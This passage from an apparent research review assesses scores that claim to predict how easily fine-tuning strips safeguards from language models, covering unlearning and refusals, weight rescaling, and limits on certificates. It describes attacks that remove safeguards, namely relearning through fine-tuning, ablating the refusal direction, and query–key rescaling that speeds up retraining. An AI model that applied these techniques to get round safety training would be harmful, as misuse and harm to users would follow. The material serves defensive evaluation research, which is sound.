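The size of the forget set also contributes to the correlation. With SP on the larger model, as the forget set grows from 1% to 10% of the data, FRAG falls from 1.63 to 0.58 and the rise in extraction strength goes from 0.206 to 0.289. For every method on that model, the smallest forget set has both the highest FRAG and the least relearning. Pooling the three sizes can therefore produce a correlation even if FRAG cannot distinguish between two models that had to forget the same material.

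Comparing models with the same forget set removes that effect. In all six combinations of model and forget-set size, NPO relearned the least of the three dense methods and had the lowest FRAG or tied for the lowest. A developer using FRAG to choose among these methods would therefore never have had a reason to pick NPO, even though it was the most durable.

The argument for FRAG applies most directly to an attacker who has only retained data, but the published correlations come from attacks that also used the forgotten data. For the retained-data attack, the correlation across the 24 models without FRP is about +0.09. On the larger model, SP relearned more than NPO from retained data at all three forget-set sizes, even though its FRAG score was hundreds of times higher.

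### Measuring relearning as a rise

Measuring relearning by the rise in extraction strength favours methods that forget little initially. On the three-billion-parameter model with the largest forget set, SP's extraction strength started at 0.217 and rose by 0.289, while NPO's started at 0.057 and rose by 0.339. SP rose less, but the attacker ends up with more of the forgotten text, 0.507 compared with 0.396. NPO also finished lower than SP for the two smaller forget sets.

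*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows the same problem with another score, which measures how much unlearning changed a model's internal structure for a particular concept. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with higher scores tended to relearn more (rank correlation 0.65), so a high score indicates fragility. Versions that unlearning had barely changed relearned almost nothing, since they had little to recover. Measuring changes to more general knowledge as well helps distinguish models that resist relearning from models that have collapsed.

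This seems to contradict the results for image classifiers, where larger changes to the weights were associated with less relearning. The two scores measure different kinds of change, and the classifiers that resisted relearning best had also lost some accuracy. Still, a developer can't assume that a bigger internal change means a more durable safeguard.

FRAG will probably do worse on new models, because Chen and colleagues chose its formula using the same models that supply the headline result. They tried five ways of measuring a weight's importance on those 15 versions of the smaller model. The reported correlations ranged from −0.92 for the formula they chose to +0.57 for one based on squared gradients.

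### From unlearning to refusals

The evidence for weight distance and FRAG comes from unlearning, and there is reason to doubt that it carries over to refusals. Computing either score requires a version of the model from just before the safeguard was added. Chat models often learn to refuse harmful requests in the same training that teaches them to follow instructions. Comparing such a model with its base model would mostly measure changes unrelated to safety.

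Like dense unlearning, refusal training usually changes most of the weights slightly. If FRAG behaves the same way on refusals, ordinary chat models would all score in the narrow range where it failed to rank the unlearned models correctly.

FRAG's argument also relies on the attacker's training text leaving the edited weights inactive, but an attack on refusals normally uses harmful requests, which are the inputs a refusal has to respond to. The argument fits accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning better. Even there, an attacker or a careless user has less to restore than in unlearning, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in place.

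A small direct test could use Guo and colleagues' two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused equally well before harmless fine-tuning. The version trained on about 10,000 safety examples kept more of its refusals afterward, so a useful score should at least be higher for that version.

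## Scores computed from a model's activations

A chat model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and much of the difference lies along a few directions. If those directions also control whether the model refuses, their arrangement might show how easily fine-tuning would disrupt refusal.

### Directions for harmfulness and refusal

At each layer, the activation for one token is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Harmful requests tend to produce points in one region of this space and harmless requests in another. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction that runs between them:

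$$r_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations disables its refusals. Later papers call it the refusal direction.

The meaning of such a direction depends on the token at which it is measured. Chat software adds fixed template tokens after the user's request to mark the start of the model's turn. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, in eight chat models at the last token of the request and at the last template token, just before the answer begins. The request probes mostly reflect what the request asks for, while the template probes are closer to the model's inclination to refuse. For example, the template probes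 flagged 47–83% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, while the request probes flagged only 1–6%.

In all eight models, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. Part of this separation came from the datasets, because the harmful and harmless requests had different sources and therefore different styles. When the requests came from new sources and the harmless ones were ordinary prompts, the figure fell to between 83% and 96%.

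### Removing a direction

A probe can show that activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it to refuse. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing one direction at a time while the model wrote its answers. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the edited activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the edit removes the component along $v$ and leaves $(0, 4)$. They made this edit at the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were farthest apart, and measured refusals on 100 harmful requests.

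| Model | No edit | Direction of greatest variation removed | Contrastive direction removed | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 2% | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 86% | 68% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | 8% | 9% | 13% | 28% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 17% | 11% | 6% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
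| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

In each of the first four models, removing at least one direction reduced refusals by more than chance would explain, while removing a random direction made little difference. The direction that reduced refusals varied across models. In Llama, removing a different direction raised refusals from 14% to 32%.

Lee and colleagues use the contrastive direction in their fragility score. Removing this direction clearly reduced refusals only in Mistral-7B-v0.2, so in most of these models the score measures separation along a direction with no clear effect on refusal. However, the edit covered only one layer, and later layers may have restored some of what it removed.

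### How the Geometric Fragility Score works

*Skin-Deep*, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, combines measurements from every layer into one number. High values are meant to indicate fragile refusals:

$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1-|\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big)$$

The calculation starts by finding a contrastive direction $v_\ell$ at each layer. If $\Sigma_\ell$ and $\Sigma_\ell^0$ describe how the activations of the released model and its base model vary across the same 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the method chooses

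$$v_\ell = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ v^\top\big(\Sigma_\ell - \alpha\,\Sigma_\ell^0\big)v, \qquad \alpha = 100$$

Subtracting $\alpha$ times the base model's variance from the released model's variance favours directions along which the released model varies and the base model hardly does. With $\alpha = 100$, a direction with a variance of 5 in the released model and 0.01 in the base model scores 5 − 1 = 4, while one with variances of 50 and 1 scores 50 − 100 = −50. Lee and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 1,000 and kept the one that gave the best separation on held-out prompts.

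The search ignores which prompts are harmful, so the next term checks whether the direction has anything to do with harm. Cohen's $d$ is the distance between the two groups' averages along $v_\ell$, divided by the typical spread within a group:

$$d_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\,\text{harmless}}}{s_\ell}$$

The weight $w_\ell$ is proportional to $\ell/L$, so the last layer has twice the weight of the middle one. The final factor reduces a layer's contribution if its contrastive direction is close to the refusal direction $r_\ell$.

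Suppose that at layer 24 of 32, harmful prompts average 1.5 along the contrastive direction and harmless prompts average −1.5, with a spread of 1.2. Then $d$ is 3.0 / 1.2 = 2.5. With a weight of 24/32 and an overlap of 0.2 with the refusal direction, the layer contributes

$$0.75 \times 2.5 \times (1 - 0.2) = 1.5.$$

An overlap of 0.6 would halve this to 0.75, even though the model separates the prompts just as well.

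### What a low score could mean

Lee and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation and not as proof, that a small harmless update may be less able to erase refusals completely when those refusals lie near the known refusal direction. Results from Gemma-2-9B, which has the greatest overlap with that direction of their four main models, give this little support. If the model's refusals depended on that direction, removing it should have weakened them, but the refusal rate only fell from 96% to 92%.

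Even if the interpretation is right, it applies only to accidental loss of safeguards. An adversary who knows that refusals lie along one direction can try to remove that direction without any training, so a model with the same low score might be easier to attack deliberately.

Weak separation also lowers the score. A model that processed harmful and harmless requests identically would score zero, the most robust score possible, even though it would have no basis for refusing one and answering the other. A rough calculation suggests this is a problem in practice. Multiplying each main model's separation on the contrastive direction by one minus its average overlap gives about 2.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.9 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These are not the published scores, which use every layer. But Mistral has the lowest figure, and so looks the most robust, even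 though it complied with 84% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. The score is therefore useful, at most, for models that already refuse reliably.

Like FRAG applied to refusals, the score can reflect changes unrelated to safety. No score computed from activations can detect a rescaling of the weights that changes how fast a model learns but leaves its activations the same.

### Prompt format and layer weights

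Lee and colleagues scored 16 models on bare prompts, without the chat formatting that normally surrounds a request. Because the format greatly affects the activations, they treat scores from the two formats as separate measurements. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the largest separation at any layer was 2.7 with bare prompts and 6.2 with chat formatting.

Weighting layers by depth can also change which model ranks as more fragile. For example, model A and model B might each have four layers, with separations after the discount of 3, 3, 1 and 1 in A and 1, 1, 2.5 and 2.5 in B. With equal weights of 1, A scores 8 and B scores 7. With weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, A scores 4.0 and B scores about 5.1, so B ranks as more fragile. Real models also differ in the depth at which separation peaks. With chat formatting, the peak was at layer 12 of 32 in one model and layer 46 of 48 in another.

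The published method is unclear about how to compare models of different depths. Its pseudocode adds up the values at each layer using weights of $\ell/L$, which total $(L+1)/2$. A 48-layer model would then score almost 50% higher than a 32-layer model with the same values at every layer. The 16 published scores range from 0.16 to 2.33, which is too low for such sums, so the researchers probably divided by the total weight. Anyone who follows the pseudocode literally could get much larger scores that are biased against deep models.

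### The test against harmless fine-tuning

The four models trained only with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, ranked as the four most fragile. Lee and colleagues treat the link to DPO as a hypothesis because the group is so small. In a separate study by Guo and colleagues, a DPO-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 67.0% of harmful requests after full-parameter training on 100 harmless examples. That result was between those for their two versions trained directly on refusals.

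To test the score directly, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with rank-8 LoRA on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples, then measured their compliance with 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Before | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
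| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the models were safe at the start, with compliance of 4% or less. Gemma had the lowest score of the five and was the only one to finish below full compliance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score predicted which initially safe model would keep the most refusals.

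A score with no predictive value would pick the right model out of five 20% of the time. Three of the other four models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which narrows the comparison. If Gemma differs from Qwen in both its activations and its response to LoRA, the two differences may be unrelated.

"Kept" also overstates the result for Gemma, which lost its refusals and regained some of them in a longer run. Its compliance was 100% after training on 10 examples and still 100% after 150. At 200 examples, compliance averaged 68% over three random seeds, which ranged from 48% to 80%. If the experiment had stopped at 150 examples, it would have shown no success for the score.

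Nearly every model reached 100% compliance, so the test also left few differences to predict. Such high compliance is surprising after so little training. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, compliance was only 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 1,600 examples with LoRA, and its compliance never exceeded 59%. The studies used different training settings and judges. Lee and colleagues combined a safety classifier with a search for telltale phrases, and the fine-tuned Gemma often began its answers with "Sure, here is", so some answers counted as compliant may have contained little harmful content after that opening.

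Some independent evidence suggests that fine-tuning weakens Gemma models' refusals relatively little. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the newer Gemma-3-12B lost at least 10 points of safety in four of 15 LoRA runs, the fewest of the eight models. Cao and colleagues did not compute the score, so their results don't show whether it is accurate.

Lee and colleagues ran no fine-tuning attack with harmful data, so their results cannot support claims about the worst case. They say the score is meant to flag fragile refusals, "not to forecast every attack outcome", and that its predictions still need validation on larger sets of held-out models. They claim a link with fine-tuning only for the seven models they tested, and more narrowly for the initially safe ones. All their prompts were in English, and they tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

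### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Guo and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). They argue that a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training mostly teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning then disrupts the routing but leaves the representations in place.

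Much of their evidence comes from gradients. For each block of weights $b$, they took 100 harmful prompts, calculated the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of the right refusal, and combined the results:

$$\hat{F}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^\top$$

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, called sharpness, indicates how strongly refusals react to a small change in the block's weights along the most sensitive direction. A high value should therefore mean that the safeguard is fragile.

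In ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. So refusals depend on fewer directions than general knowledge does. Extra training on about 10,000 safety examples reduced sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Full-parameter training on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the last layer, while sharpness for science questions rose by a factor of 1.2.

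The researchers translated intermediate activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The signal for refusal words survived the harmless training, but the signal for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, a technique called activation patching. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words at the start of the answer. But only a final normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying its activation almost guarantees the same first word and can't show which earlier layer caused the change.

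The recovery experiments are better evidence that the model keeps its ability to refuse. Training on ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after an attack with 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples did the same after an attack with 5,000 harmless ones. Starting every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without any extra training, reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256.

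Guo and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that a few unusual examples cause most of the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. They fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that one published method ranked as least conflicting. Compliance still reached 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples, so conflict may make the loss of refusals worse, but refusals fail without it. A different ranking method gave less consistent results, and for one of the three versions, the examples it ranked as safer did more damage than random ones.

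### Whether sharpness could predict fragility

The elevenfold rise in sharpness appears only after fine-tuning, so it can't serve as a warning. The values before fine-tuning would have been misleading, because a large difference in sharpness came with only a modest benefit. The version of Llama trained with about 10,000 safety examples was around a hundred times flatter than the ordinary one, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still brought its compliance to 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary version.

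Part of the flatness probably reflects how well the model had learned its training data. Suppose a model either refuses, with probability $p$, or complies. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$, so the contribution to $\hat{F}$ is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 makes this a hundred times smaller, whether or not the refusal has become harder to undo. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness on prompts from the same set they had used for the extra safety training, where $p$ would be especially high. The later rise in sharpness could likewise have occurred because $p$ fell.

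They did not test whether sharpness, or its concentration in a few directions, predicts which of several models will fail sooner. Their results suggest that no single ranking would be right for every kind of fine-tuning. Among three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the one with 256 extra safety examples complied most often after full-parameter training on 100 harmless examples (72.4%), least often after LoRA on the same number (0.1%), and most often again after LoRA on 5,000 examples (21.2%).

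### How activations change during fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues tracked the harmful and harmless directions through 138 harmless fine-tuning runs, 120 with LoRA and 18 with full-parameter training. They trained their probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. In 84 runs, harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every run, including one that left a model complying with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last template token, however, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the runs that weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other runs. Across all 138 runs, models whose compliance rose more tended to keep less of this separation (rank correlation −0.87).

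This finding supports the routing account and may also explain why other studies seem to disagree. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that fine-tuning markedly reduces the separation between harmful and harmless activations. Both findings could be correct if the measurements came from different tokens.

The Geometric Fragility Score may measure the part of the process that harmless fine-tuning leaves unchanged. With bare prompts, the last token belongs to the request, and Cao and colleagues found that separation there was unrelated to the loss of refusals.

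The strong correlation describes models after fine-tuning and is little evidence of what a developer could know beforehand. Cao and colleagues checked whether the original model's probe scores could predict which harmful requests would later get through. The scores distinguished requests that got through from those that did not with an accuracy of 0.45 to 0.68, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing. After fine-tuning, the same probes reached 0.70 to 0.96. Most of the requests that succeeded were not borderline cases in the original model.

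A very short training run could be a compromise. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, the separation at the last template token had fallen to a median of 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final level of 45%. Compliance had by then risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) similarly found that the refusal direction moves most early in instruction training. An evaluator could use this early shift to compare training datasets or settings for one model.

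Comparing different models this way would be unreliable. Qwen3-32B kept 57–76% of its separation in runs that weakened its refusals, while Gemma-3-12B kept only 42–50% in five runs that raised compliance by at most eight points. The method also requires some fine-tuning, and Cao and colleagues tested it only with harmless data.

### Hazardous words behind a refusal

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an activation score alongside harmful fine-tuning. They made pairs of models from Qwen1.5 at three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first trained on 1,000 harmful answers and then received the same safety training. Both refused almost every request in a standard test.

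The score is computed by translating a model's intermediate activations into words while the model is writing a safe answer. A language model then checks the 20 most strongly favoured words at each point and counts those that name a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. A high count is meant to indicate that the safeguards are fragile. In one case, "phishing" appeared among the words translated from a model that was refusing to help with a deception.

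Models with earlier harmful training had higher counts at all three sizes, and their refusals broke down faster early in a new round of harmful training. The difference in counts was small, about 0.1 words out of 20, and it depended on the translation method. A simpler and more common method reduced it to 0.05 or less, and for the smallest model it disappeared.

The experiment is only weak evidence that the count predicts durability, because the earlier harmful training could have changed the activations and the durability separately. Yang and colleagues also compared models that differed only in whether they had seen harmful examples, whereas a developer would want to compare models with different designs and safety training.

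### Training a model to satisfy a probe

If a score from activations takes little compute, developers will be tempted to train models to improve it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a related idea, using probes on a model's activations to guide safety training. The resulting models gave few harmful answers, and two of them averaged harmfulness scores of 0.09 and 0.08 out of 1. LoRA training on 400 harmless conversations then raised these scores to 0.83 and 0.91. An ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same training.

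These probes were not designed to measure durability, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a dedicated fragility score. But all four probe-trained models lost their safety without any harmful examples.

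## What theory says a score on the released model can guarantee

A fragility score can help rank models even if it is sometimes wrong, but proving that a model will withstand a given amount of fine-tuning is much harder. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed that some measurements of a released model can't support such a proof on their own, because two models with the same measurement can learn at very different speeds.

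### Recovery time and certificates

Recovery time is the number of training steps an attack needs to succeed, and $T_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta)$ is the shortest recovery time within an attack family. A certificate converts a score $s(\theta)$ into a proved minimum:

$$B\big(s(\theta)\big) \le T_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta) \quad \text{for every model } \theta \text{ in a stated class}$$

For example, a certificate for weight distance would let a developer state that every unlearned model at least 100 units from its original takes at least 500 steps to relearn, at any learning rate below $10^{-4}$. A single counterexample would refute this claim, whereas a correlation can hold despite many exceptions.

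A certified minimum number of training steps is informative only if it is greater than one, since every attack on a model that isn't already harmful takes at least one step. Rosati and colleagues count only training steps, so a certificate about the attacker's total effort would also have to include any work the attacker does on the weights before training.

### Rescaling a model without changing its answers

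Some changes to a model's weights leave every output the same but affect how fast the model learns. Rosati and colleagues use one that applies to attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. An attention layer multiplies activations by query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$, then takes dot products of the results. Multiplying $W_Q$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $W_K$ by $\alpha$ leaves every dot product, and therefore every output, the same.

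A toy model with one query weight $q$ and one key weight $k$ shows the effect on training. Suppose the output is $qk$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the error with respect to that output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output by approximately

$$\Delta(qk) \approx -\eta\,\delta\,(q^2 + k^2).$$

If $q = 2$ and $k = 3$, the output is 6 and the bracket is 13. Multiplying $q$ by 10 and dividing $k$ by 10 gives $q = 20$ and $k = 0.3$. The output is still 6, but the bracket is now about 400, so the same step moves the output about 31 times as far.

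In a full model, plain gradient descent on the rescaled weights has the same effect as training the original weights with learning rates of $\eta/\alpha^2$ for the queries and $\eta\alpha^2$ for the keys. An attacker can do the rescaling in one pass through the weights, without data or training.

### The limit on certificates

If a score is the same for every rescaled version of a model, a certificate that uses it must give the same number of steps for all of them. That number has to be true of the version that recovers fastest:

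$$B\big(s(\theta)\big) \le \inf_{\alpha}\, T(\theta_\alpha; A)$$

Here $\theta_\alpha$ is the model after rescaling by $\alpha$, and $A$ is a fixed attack. If three versions recover in 280, 90 and 25 steps, the certificate can't guarantee more than 25 steps for any of them. It could still be useful if even the fastest version took 10,000 steps.

An attacker who knows about rescaling can turn any version of the model into any other before training. Only the fastest version matters against such an attacker, so the developer gains no protection by releasing a slow one.

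### Recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues mainly argue against the idea that a model will be hard to retrain if it contains no hazardous information. They measure information by mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent. Rescaling doesn't change mutual information, so the limit above applies. But the limit alone doesn't show that the fastest version to retrain can be retrained quickly, so they constructed a model that can.

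The input $x$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is $x$ itself. The model's output is $ax$, and its developer releases it with $a = 0$. It outputs 0 for every input and so reveals nothing about the answer. The error and its gradient are

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2, \qquad L'(0) = -1.$$

One step with a learning rate of 1 gives $a = 1$, which makes the model always right. A certificate that relies only on mutual information therefore can't guarantee more than one step, even when the mutual information is zero.

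Conversely, two settings with the same information score can differ in whether they recover in one step or not at all. Suppose the output is instead $abx$. The settings $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ both produce 0 for every input, so they have the same score. One step of gradient descent from $(0, 1)$ again gives perfect answers, but at $(0, 0)$ both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the settings.

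These examples are easy for the attacker because the input already contains the answer, which leaves very little to learn. They don't show that a language model trained without hazardous texts would recover as quickly. But such a model may have learned related chemistry or biology from harmless texts, and mutual information with the excluded documents does not measure that knowledge. Rosati and colleagues say that their result limits what information removal alone can certify, and that filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks.

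The order of training can also affect the speed of recovery. In another of their constructions, a one-parameter model is trained on one harmful example among many safe ones. Its final weight reveals the harmful label exactly, whether the harmful example came first or last. With 100 examples, an original learning rate of 0.5, an attack learning rate of 0.1 and an error threshold of 0.01, recovery takes 19 steps if the harmful example came first and 12 if it came last. In experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, recovery also tended to be faster when the relevant material came later in training.

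### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues tested rescaling on two of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on strongly filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned each on 1,173 of WMDP's biosecurity questions and kept another 100 for testing. Every attack took one pass of 293 steps through the training questions and updated all the weights by plain gradient descent on small batches. The learning rate was always $2.5\times10^{-4}$, and three random seeds varied the order of the questions.

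| Model | Rescaling ($\alpha$) | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Median steps to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions (69.3% and 68.9%, respectively). It could also make the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the durability reported by O'Brien and colleagues is an artefact of how the weights happened to be scaled.

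That conclusion goes too far. The original attacks used 10,000 steps of training on thousands of scientific papers, while this one used brief training on exam questions. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on the test, although with only 100 questions a gap that small could be chance. The comparison also favours the filtered model, because the researchers rescaled it to train faster but left the unfiltered model at its original scale. A fairer test would search for the scale at which each model trains fastest.

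The attack may have damaged the slowed unfiltered model rather than just teaching it slowly. After the attack, the model's accuracy on the test questions was 42.7%, below the 52.8% that O'Brien and colleagues measured on the full set before any attack. Dividing the query weights by 24 has the same effect as raising their learning rate 576-fold, so the training steps may have overshot, as they seem to have done in failed attacks on TAR. An attacker who saw this could try a lower learning rate.

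Even so, the experiment shows that rescaling can shrink or reverse the gap between two models under a given attack without changing the knowledge stored in either one at release.

### Smaller and more controlled tests

The effect was larger in BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model. Rosati and colleagues trained it to sort news stories into four topics and then to forget two of them. Its accuracy on the forgotten topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4% on average, where guessing gives 50%. In one run, relearning them took 280 steps. After they multiplied the query weights by 32 and divided the key weights by 32, relearning took 25 steps with the same batches of data.

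They tried three learning rates for each version and kept the fastest result. Both versions did best at the highest rate, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also used only one random seed.

Another experiment shows how easily a fixed learning rate can make a model look durable. The researchers froze Pythia-160M and trained only a small matrix on top of it, which started at zero so that the released model revealed nothing about the task. They multiplied the matrix's input by a constant $s$, which did not change the released model's output.

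| Scale $s$ | Median recovery time at a learning rate of 0.1 | Learning rate that cancels the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 0.1 |
| 0.125 | 11 steps | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 51 steps | 40 |
| 0.02 | 306 steps | 250 |
| 0.015 | More than 500 steps | 444 |

The last column gives the learning rate, $0.1/s^2$, at which the attack follows the same course as at $s = 1$. A learning rate of 250 would normally be absurd, so an evaluator who searched only the usual range could mistake this slowdown for durability.

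### Which fragility scores change under rescaling

Rosati and colleagues did not apply their argument to fragility scores. The results in this table are deduced from the scores' published formulas, not from experiments.

| Score | A high value is meant to indicate | Effect of query–key rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric Fragility Score | Fragile | None |
| Count of hazardous words in activations | Fragile | None |
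| VISAGE, with query and key weights normalised separately | Robust | None |
| VISAGE, with query and key weights normalised together | Robust | Can change |
| Weight distance | Robust | Changes, and can grow without limit |
| FRAG | Robust | Can change |
| Sharpness of refusals | Fragile | Can change |

Lee and colleagues compute the Geometric Fragility Score only from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. Query–key rescaling doesn't change what any attention layer adds, so the residual stream and the score stay the same. If rescaling sped up an attack on a chat model as much as it did for BERT-Tiny, a version that lasted 280 steps and one that lasted 25 would get the same score. The same is true of any other score computed only from the residual stream.

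Weight distance has the opposite problem. Suppose an unlearning method changes nothing, so the original and released toy models both have weights $(2, 3)$. Rescaling the released model to $(20, 0.3)$ raises the distance from 0 to about 18. The model has forgotten nothing and its first training step is 31 times as effective, yet it looks more robust by weight distance.

FRAG compares the change in each weight with that weight's importance in the original model, and Chen and colleagues normally include attention layers in the calculation. Rescaling adds changes to those layers that are unrelated to forgetting. This would probably pull a high score towards zero, since random noise scored close to zero in their experiments.

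A different rescaling could raise FRAG. In the earlier example of a layer with three weights, setting the first to zero gave a score of 0.91. Doubling that weight instead gives the same squared change, and so the same score. In a Llama model, a developer could double a neuron's outgoing weights and halve some of its incoming weights without changing the model's answers. If the developer chose neurons that are active mainly on the material to be forgotten, FRAG could rise without the model forgetting anything.

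One remedy would be to put every model on a standard scale before computing distance or FRAG, for example by making the query and key weights in each attention head equally large. This would prevent the query–key trick, and similar rules could cover other rescalings. But every rescaled version of a model would then get the same score, so the limit above would apply to any certificate that used that score.

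### VISAGE depends on how the software groups weights

Peng and colleagues scale the random changes in VISAGE to the size of each layer's weights, specifically to remove effects of this kind. It works if the software treats the query and key weights as separate layers. Rescaling then enlarges the random change to the queries by $\alpha$ and shrinks the change to the keys by $\alpha$. In the toy model, with random changes $d_q$ and $d_k$ of relative size $a$, the two factors cancel:

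$$\alpha\,(q + a\,d_q)\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha}\,(k + a\,d_k) = (q + a\,d_q)(k + a\,d_k)$$

VISAGE is then the same for every version, and a certificate using it could guarantee only what the fastest version allows.

The cancellation fails if the software measures the size of the query and key weights together. With weights $(2, 3)$, a random change of one tenth of their combined size in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves the output from 6 to 7.3. With weights $(20, 0.3)$, whose combined size is much larger, the same procedure moves it from 6 to about 40. The model would probably stop refusing at smaller values of $a$, so VISAGE would change even though the released model answers every prompt as before.

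Either case can occur in practice. Common software stores query and key weights in separate matrices for Llama and Mistral models but combines them with other attention weights in Pythia models. A program that normalises one stored matrix at a time would therefore leave VISAGE unchanged for Llama but not for Pythia.

### Curvature and the number of steps

Gradients and curvature change under rescaling, so they are more promising as a basis for certificates. In BERT-Tiny, rescaling roughly doubled a measure of how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The measure moved in the right direction, but recovery became 11 times faster.

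*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, an earlier paper from the same group, starts from a standard result in optimisation. If $L$ is the largest curvature of the error surface, gradient descent needs a learning rate of about $1/L$ to be sure of making progress. For a simple bowl-shaped surface, the best method that uses only gradients can get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest error in approximately

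$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps, where $\theta_*$ is the lowest point. Making $L$ 10,000 times larger multiplies this number by 100.

The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough on such a surface, but a certificate needs a minimum number that every attack must take. An attack could succeed in far fewer steps than the formula gives, especially if the direction of greatest curvature has little to do with harmful behaviour. Language models' error surfaces are also not simple bowls.

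### Slowing training on purpose

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also introduces SpecDef, a defence that raises curvature without changing the model's answers. It greatly enlarges the strongest components of a few weight matrices and inserts an extra layer beside each one to cancel the effect. The researchers tried it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, relearning took 26 to 120 steps on average, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000, every attack using AdamW made the model diverge, usually within about 10 steps.

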